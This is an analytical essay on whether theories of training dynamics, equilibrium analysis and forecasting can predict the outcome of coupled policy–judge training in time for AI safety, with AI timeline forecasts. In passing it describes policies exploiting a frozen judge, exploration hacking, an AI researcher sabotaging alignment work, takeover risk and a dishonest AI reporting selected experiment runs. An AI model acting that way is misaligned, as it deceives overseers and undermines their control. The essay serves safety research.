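Experiments by Cheng and colleagues show why such a theory would be useful. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. On 240 questions with 16 responses each, Qwen's average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the original model's responses to the same question. Training may not have created those strategies, because 16 samples have a 44% chance of missing a strategy that the model uses 5% of the time. Cheng and colleagues report that the gains and losses are compatible with their theory, but this is an explanation after the fact. A forecast would have required the overlaps and the list of valid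 strategies beforehand.

### A summary theory of a coupled case

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, do treat a coupled case. A single model answers each question several times, uses its own scores to help pick one answer, and trains on that answer. Let s be the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary answers, meaning the negative log-probability that it gives them, and v its uncertainty about the answers it picks. Their equations are

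s' = −αE

v' = −βE

E = k(s − v) − b,

where α, β, k and b are constants and α is larger than β. The gap between s and v drives both of them down, and it closes exponentially until it reaches b/k.

Every state with that gap is a fixed point, so equilibrium analysis would give a line of possible endings. Solving the equations from the starting values gives the one that training reaches. With α = 2, β = 1 and b = 0, a model that starts at s = 1 and v = 0.6 ends with both at 0.2. If v starts at 0.7 instead, both end at 0.4.

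Sun and colleagues fitted these equations to training runs with several models and found that the exponential curves matched. They also derived the prediction that if the model gets a limited amount of help from an outside verifier, the timing of that help makes little difference to the final result. Their experiments supported this.

The theory predicts a model's uncertainty, though, and a model can become certain of wrong answers, as self-consistency training shows. It also assumes that the two quantities always fall together, so it can't be used to predict whether a policy and judge would cycle. Sun and colleagues chose the equations to resemble a physical system because they consider deriving them from the network's training intractable at present. Someone applying the equations to a new model would have to estimate the constants from part of its training run.

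### Curves fitted to early training

Developers can also fit a curve without explaining it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R is the share of correct responses, C is the amount of computation and R₀ is the starting level. A is the level that the curve approaches, C_mid is the computation at which half of the gain has arrived, and B controls how steep the rise is.

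They measured accuracy on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, using automated checkers to mark the answers. Their longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve above and a power law, the usual choice for pre-training, to different parts of this run. The table shows the final level, A, from each fit.

| GPU-hours used for the fit | A from the curve above | A from a power law |
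|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 0.645 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.645 | 0.74 |
| 0 to 100,000 | 0.655 | – |

So the estimates from the first half of the run and from the full run differ by 0.01. In three repeats of a smaller run, A varied by at most 0.015 either way, and Khatri and colleagues use a margin of error of 0.02.

This is impressive, but doubling the computation left little further gain to predict. With the fitted values for this setup, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909, the policy had already made 93% of its eventual gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and would have made 98% at 100,000. The predicted further rise was at most 0.03, so a forecaster who assumed no improvement would have been nearly as accurate. The fit is more useful for comparing training methods, because some that look better early level off lower.

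The forecasts also hold only for stable runs. The method that Khatri and colleagues started from became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe after 6,000. In the unstable runs, a growing share of responses hit the length limit. Khatri and colleagues recommend watching that share as a warning sign. It gives information about the training path that the accuracy curve doesn't contain.

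Cheng and colleagues ran a harder test that included tasks outside the training set. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs and forecast performance up to step 350, at nearly twice the computation. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but much less reliable for coding and planning. The best formula also differed between the runs. One run kept improving in proportion to the logarithm of computation, while the other, which had coding problems added to its training data, levelled off as in the formula above. The two formulas were often nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 steps, so it was hard to choose between them from the early data. Cheng and colleagues derive both from their model of strategy choice, but only as approximations over a limited stretch of training.

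Neither project trained a judge alongside the policy. When the checkers are reliable, forecasting reward also forecasts accuracy, but with a learned judge the same method would forecast the judge's scores. In Hong and colleagues' frozen-judge run, those scores rose almost to their maximum as accuracy fell. A run that trains both the policy and the judge might not follow this kind of curve. In the toy game of flattery and penalty, the curve would fit the first half of the cycle well and predict that flattery stays near −1, but flattery then climbs back to 1.

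### When nobody can forecast a single run

Better theory may not be enough to forecast the training path, because learning in games can be chaotic. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer showed this for rock–paper–scissors in *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two-Person Game* (2002). In chaotic learning, unlike simple cycling, tiny differences between two runs grow exponentially.

In a simple made-up example based on the toy game, flattery, x, lies between 0 and 1, and each round of training changes it to 4x(1 − x).

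Two runs that start at 0.3 and 0.300001 stay close at first, but the difference between them roughly doubles every round, and after about 20 rounds they are no more alike than two unrelated runs. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten rounds. In real training, the random sampling of responses alone creates differences far larger than 0.000001.

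The distribution of outcomes across many runs is still predictable. If we start 10,000 runs within a millionth of 0.3, about 20% of them will have flattery below 0.1 after 30 rounds. We can calculate this from the rule without following any run, because the share of runs below a level c settles at (2/π) arcsin √c. A developer who needs flattery below 0.1 therefore knows that about one run in five will succeed, but can't tell in advance whether a particular run will.

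This works because the runs' later behavior doesn't depend on where they started. It does depend on the starting point for runs on the circle of the original toy game, and for runs of self-consistency training, where the starting policy largely determines which answer wins. In those cases, a forecaster also needs to know how the starting states are distributed. Such a forecast gives only probabilities, so a developer who can afford only one large run still needs to test the finished model.

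In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011), Galla and Farmer studied two-player games with many strategies and randomly drawn payoffs. They found chaos in many dimensions at once, and conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any algorithm. Strategies were less likely to converge if the game wasn't zero-sum, particularly if the players had long memories. Yet Galla and Farmer could predict the type of behaviour in advance by locating a game and its learning parameters on a diagram of stable and unstable regions. So a forecaster may be able to predict that training won't settle, but not where it will be at any given step.

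Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, prove that learning in simple games can reproduce essentially any system of differential equations that describes smooth motion. They conclude that no training algorithm is likely to work for every game, and that developers should put more effort into designing the game. Their theorem shows that such games exist, but not that a typical policy and judge are playing one. None of these three works studied language models, and a policy that climbs a fixed judge's score in small, exact steps can't be chaotic. But they count against the claim that only a theory of the path is worth having, because in a chaotic game even a complete and correct theory of the path would fail to forecast a single long run.

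### Changing the optimiser to suit the theory

De Luca, Gatti and Silverstein (2023), in *Improving Energy Conserving Descent for Machine Learning*, try to make use of chaos in training. They treat training as the motion of a physical system that never loses energy. Ordinary gradient descent is like a ball rolling through thick syrup, which stops in the first hollow it reaches. A system without friction keeps moving, and if its motion is chaotic enough, it visits different regions with known probabilities. De Luca and colleagues design the motion so that most of the probability lies where the loss is low. They report that the method matches or beats popular optimisers on a range of machine learning problems.

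The UK government is now funding a test of this approach on a larger scale. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will study whether the method makes the results of training modern AI systems easier to predict. They will also test a change to transformer attention blocks that could speed up convergence, and examine whether they can steer training toward complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones.

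Knowing the probability of each setting of the weights wouldn't be enough to predict how the model will behave. If that probability depends only on loss, a setting that produces an honest policy is as likely as one with the same loss that produces a dishonest policy. Which kind of policy is more likely then depends on how many settings produce each. Singular learning theory suggests that simpler solutions occupy more volume in weight space, which would favour a misaligned policy if it were the simpler one. The project would have to measure or change those volumes to gain the control it is aiming for.

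Coupled training is a further problem because the method treats a single loss as potential energy. When the policy and judge have no potential, as in the toy game, the known probabilities wouldn't apply without new theory.

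## What the answer means for doubts that deep learning theory will arrive in time

Theories of the training path have barely begun to cover coupled training, and some forecasters expect AI to transform society within a few years. This leads some people to doubt that safety research should depend on theory at all. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To know that a powerful AI system is safe, developers must be able to predict the result of coupled training with several stages.
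2. Only a theory of the training path can give them such predictions.
3. That theory is far off.
4. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, is nearer.
5. So safety work shouldn't rely on a theory of deep learning.

This numbered version is reconstructed from claims that different writers have defended or attacked separately. The closest published match is a list of objections that Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) raise and answer in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. The objections include that decades of work have produced no theory, that large language models are too complex for one, and that AI will understand itself before people understand it.

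The conclusion does not follow from the premises. If safety requires these predictions and nobody can make them in time, no other research can replace them, and the safe course is to delay the systems. Someone who prefers to rely on experiments has to weaken the first premise and say that predictions would help but developers can manage without them.

### Who accepts the premises

In its learning theory agenda, UK AISI argues that safety needs predictions. It wants developers to be able to steer training as it happens, as well as evaluate the final checkpoint. If they could forecast that a learning-rate schedule would lead a model to behave harmfully, they could intervene before the model did any harm and before paying for the whole run. UK AISI warns that without a theory, developers are building artificial general intelligence (AGI) by trial and error.

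The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* takes the opposite view. It argues that basically all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often with crude hacks, and predicts that alignment will come the same way. History offers some support. Simon and colleagues point out that steam engines came before thermodynamics and that people built aeroplanes by trial and error before there was a good theory of flight. Although they expect theory to follow practice in deep learning too, their examples also show how much engineers can do without a theory. But those engineers could learn from accidents. The alignment team at UK AISI works on AI systems that could cause egregious harm while outside human control, and even one accident with such a system might be unacceptable.

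The team also doubts that experiments on today's models provide enough evidence about later ones. UK AISI warns that tasks people can easily check may be unusually easy for alignment methods, so methods that succeed on them could still fail on other tasks.

Simon and colleagues come closest to agreeing that only a theory of the training path will do. They review statistical and information-theoretic approaches to deep learning and conclude that both lead back to studying the training process. They expect the theory they hope for, which they call learning mechanics, to describe coarse statistics and average cases. They place it furthest from the study of a model's personality and goals, with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, in between. So a mature learning mechanics might predict a policy's test loss very precisely and still leave open whether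 the policy is honest.

They also start from a definition of a deep learning system that leaves out coupled training. The definition consists of an architecture, a dataset, an objective and a learning rule. It takes the dataset and objective as given in advance, but coupled training changes both. One of their open questions is whether simple solvable models could be extended to reinforcement learning.

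All this supports the premise that the theory is far off. Simon and colleagues expect building up to large language models to "take considerable time". They list ten open problems they expect the field to solve in the next decade, and none is about two models that train each other.

They reject the conclusion anyway, because a partial theory can be useful long before a complete one exists. Their example is the learning rate. Under the standard setup, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so a rate tuned on a small model is too high for a large one. Theorists worked out how to rescale the network and its updates so that the best rate stays nearly constant. Developers can now tune the rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one, although nobody can predict the training trajectory of either. A similar result for coupled training might let developers find stable settings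 for a small policy and judge and then scale them up.

When the theory arrives also depends on how many people work on it. UK AISI estimates that existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as now work on alignment, and says that most of these problems don't depend on progress on the others.

*Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* also replies to these doubts. It argues that assuming future systems will be neural networks is safer than assuming they will resemble the language models of 2023, especially if powerful AI arrives soon, and more specific than assuming only that they will be agents of some kind. By this standard, a theorem about the equilibria of a debate game is very durable, since it would still hold if developers replaced neural networks with something else. But because the theorem assumes nothing about neural networks, it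 can't establish that training one will reach any of those equilibria.

### Three answers about fixed points

The sceptic argues that only a theory of the training trajectory can predict the result of training. Equilibrium analysis is a reason to question this claim, and the better fixed points alone predict the result, the weaker the sceptic's argument is.

If equilibrium analysis is enough by itself, perhaps because each round of training is a contraction, then developers don't have to predict the training path, and the sceptic's argument fails as stated. Developers still need a theory of the game and its update rule, because they have to know what the fixed points are like and show that the required conditions hold for real networks. Large-model training probably doesn't meet those conditions exactly, so the sceptic can reply that such a proof is as distant as a theory of the path.

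A developer can answer this doubt by changing the training method, such as by freezing the judge or limiting how far the policy can move from the initial model. Neither change has to wait for new theory, though a policy can exploit a frozen judge, and a tight limit restricts what the policy can learn. The sceptic is therefore wrong about any property that these changes can secure, though such properties may be modest.

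Fixed points may be enough only when developers also have evidence that training converged. UK AISI takes this position, pairing asymptotic guarantees with theoretical and empirical evidence that training will converge. It chose this combination because experiments on current models may be too weak and full formal verification may be too hard. Its learning theory agenda likewise states that safety properties proved for game equilibria hold only if training "sufficiently converges".

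To rely on equilibrium analysis, developers need an equilibrium theorem and some reason to believe that a pair of models that has stopped improving is at an equilibrium of the game. UK AISI thinks that finding such a reason will probably require some understanding of what happens inside the models. It notes that learning theory can be used to tell when training gets close to the optimum, but only if everything is convex. It hopes for better results from theories closer to real networks, such as singular learning theory.

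That still requires theory, but less of it. A theory of the path has to predict a state that doesn't exist yet, whereas developers can look for evidence of convergence in a pair of models they already have. They can examine the pair's weights, train new opponents against it, and repeat the tests as often as their resources allow. So even if a full theory of the path is far off, a sceptic who doubts that this approach can work in time would have to argue separately that good evidence of convergence is far off too.

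In 2025, UK AISI described itself as "currently far from being able to develop safety cases based on asymptotic guarantees". It named two obstacles, obfuscated arguments and exploration hacking. Prover-estimator debate has since addressed the first in theory, under strong assumptions, but the safety case sketch offers no robust test for the second. On this evidence, the sceptic is right that nobody should rely on an equilibrium proof today, but the reason is the lack of evidence about convergence rather than the lack of a theory of the training trajectory.

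Finally, fixed points may not be enough even with such evidence, because the policy and judge may cycle or developers may stop training long before they settle. A prediction then needs some information about the path, though perhaps not much. In self-consistency training, sampling the untrained policy often shows which answer is likely to dominate after training. UK AISI asks for something similar on a larger scale: a map of the kinds of outcome, the training conditions that lead to each, and quantities that developers could monitor with little compute during a run to intervene early.

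If no such shortcut works, the sceptic's conclusion stands, and the situation may be worse than the sceptic argues. In a chaotic game, even a complete theory of the path couldn't forecast how an individual long run would go. And if learning mechanics predicts only averages, it could arrive on time and still not answer the question about honesty. The remaining options are to redesign the training, test the finished model, or not deploy it.

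People who prefer to test finished models have a good point, because a test works the same way whether training settled, cycled or stopped early. But developers have to know what to test for, and theory can help with that. For example, nobody can directly check a debate-trained model's answers to questions that are too hard for people. The theorem about prover-estimator debate assumes that arguments are stable, meaning that small errors in the parts don't overturn the conclusion, and researchers can look for instability in arguments that people do understand. UK AISI suggests using safety cases this way, since researchers may be able to validate some assumptions without evaluating a model on superhuman tasks.

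UK AISI funds a mixture of theoretical and empirical research. Its *Our priority research areas* lists topics roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and says that the amount of detail about a topic does not indicate its importance.

### How near is transformative AI?

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes regular forecasts of AI progress, moved its timelines a lot during 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In August, the group compared three ways to forecast this milestone, using the length of tasks AI can complete, how much it speeds up programmers, and company revenue. The three gave similar dates, and the group's forecasts moved only slightly earlier.

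Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

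All the forecasters in the group now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They define this as an AI good enough that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Other forecasts are much later. The table includes two questions from AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, described in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It also includes a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events). The definition of AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute survey comes from Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), and the survey's median date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

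| Forecasters | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | a company prefers AI researchers alone to the best human researchers alone | probably 2027 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026 | AI beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | median of 2050 |
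| AI researchers, December 2024 | machines can take over every occupation | 50% chance by 2098 |

The same survey of AI researchers produced dates 56 years apart for two events that sound almost alike. Portfolio reports that the survey team can't fully explain the gap, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. Only 10% of those invited replied, and staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

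The slower forecasts also have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to give less weight to 2050, although 18 months can't show who is right about the next twenty years. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also answered months before METR's report.

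Not everyone accepts the AI Futures Project's dates either. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He warns that some people are overreacting, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. METR's report is hard for outsiders to check because the public version leaves out some of the findings that mattered most to its conclusions. The AI Futures forecasters published in a hurry and say they may have made errors, although they think these are very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions. Their forecast could also change again after the next report, since it changed so much after this one.

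Of these events, the arrival of the AI researcher probably matters most for the sceptic's argument, because such a system could help build its successors and sabotage the work. The debate safety case covers a system of roughly this kind. If one arrives in 2027 or 2028, a theory that needs another decade will be too late. If one arrives in 2050, that decade would end 14 years earlier, but solving the ten problems listed by Simon and colleagues wouldn't by itself produce a theory of coupled training.

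A complete theory of the training trajectory will therefore probably not arrive in time, and it would be reckless to stake a system's safety on it. This is a weaker reason to stop working on the theory, because even the forecasters at the AI Futures Project leave a 35% to 65% chance that full automation of white-collar work won't be possible before 2028, and partial results might be useful before then.

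The date is also partly a matter of choice. The AI Futures Project assumes that progress is as fast as technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. According to Zvi, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months at the current pace, and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. The sceptic's premises, read strictly, lead to these conclusions, and a long enough pause would give the theory more time.

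### Can AI speed up the theory?

Deep learning theory might take less than a decade if AI is now good enough at mathematics. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic later used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the report holds up, there are few open problems in the mathematics of learning that we can safely assume are too hard for AI.

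Sceptics may then ask why people should bother with theory if AI will soon do it better. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs are more likely to come from scientists working with AI than from AI alone, and that human oversight will require a theory people can understand. Their prediction about breakthroughs, made in April 2026, looks less secure after the November forecasts, but their argument about oversight doesn't depend on those forecasts. At one line per second, the original Lean proof would take 201 days to read without a break, and the shorter version would take 21 hours.

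A computer checks the steps of a Lean proof, so nobody has to read the proof to trust it, but someone still has to read the theorem's statement and decide whether it is the right one. That is easy for the Riemann hypothesis, whose meaning mathematicians settled long ago, and much harder for a theorem about honest AI. UK AISI notes that debate currently targets correctness instead of honesty, and lists a formal definition of honesty as an open problem.

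More proofs would help. A formal check would have caught the mistake in the first version of the prover-estimator theorem and the invalid step in the convergence proof by Juneja and colleagues. AI could also look for theorems with weaker assumptions. For example, UK AISI would like to know whether a debate can tolerate less stable arguments if the debaters make only accidental mistakes.

However, a proof can't show that its assumptions describe a real training run. Even if a computer confirmed every step of the proof that COMAL's last iterate converges, the proof's strong assumption about the equilibrium would still be implausible for a language model. Likewise, researchers can learn how stable human arguments are only by studying arguments and the people who judge them. The experiments UK AISI wants include making small changes to the outputs of people and AI systems to see how much the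 results change, and checking whether obfuscated arguments appear in real debates between models.

AI can speed up some of this work too. Simon and colleagues point out that experiments on neural networks are unusually easy to repeat, because researchers can record every weight and gradient. But experiments with human judges take as long as the judges need to think, and nobody can test an assumption about the next generation of models until one exists.

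Suppose the theory needs ten years of work at today's pace, and half of that work is mathematics. If AI did the mathematics instantly, the other half would still take five years. If nine of the ten years were mathematics, only one year would remain. To finish by the end of 2028, the whole project would have to go about five times as fast as it does today. The same AI systems are speeding up the development of more powerful ones, so they make the theory more likely to arrive in time only if they speed it up more than they speed up that development.

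Developers also have to decide whether to trust the AI that does the research. A Lean proof is as reliable from a dishonest system as from an honest one, provided people check what it proves. But in an experiment, a dishonest system could choose which runs to report or design a test that the model under study was bound to pass. UK AISI also points out that honesty may be necessary for trusting automated alignment research but isn't sufficient, because an honest AI researcher can still be wrong. Developers who use AI to test a theory's assumptions therefore need to repeat the important experiments independently, which uses up some of the time they saved.
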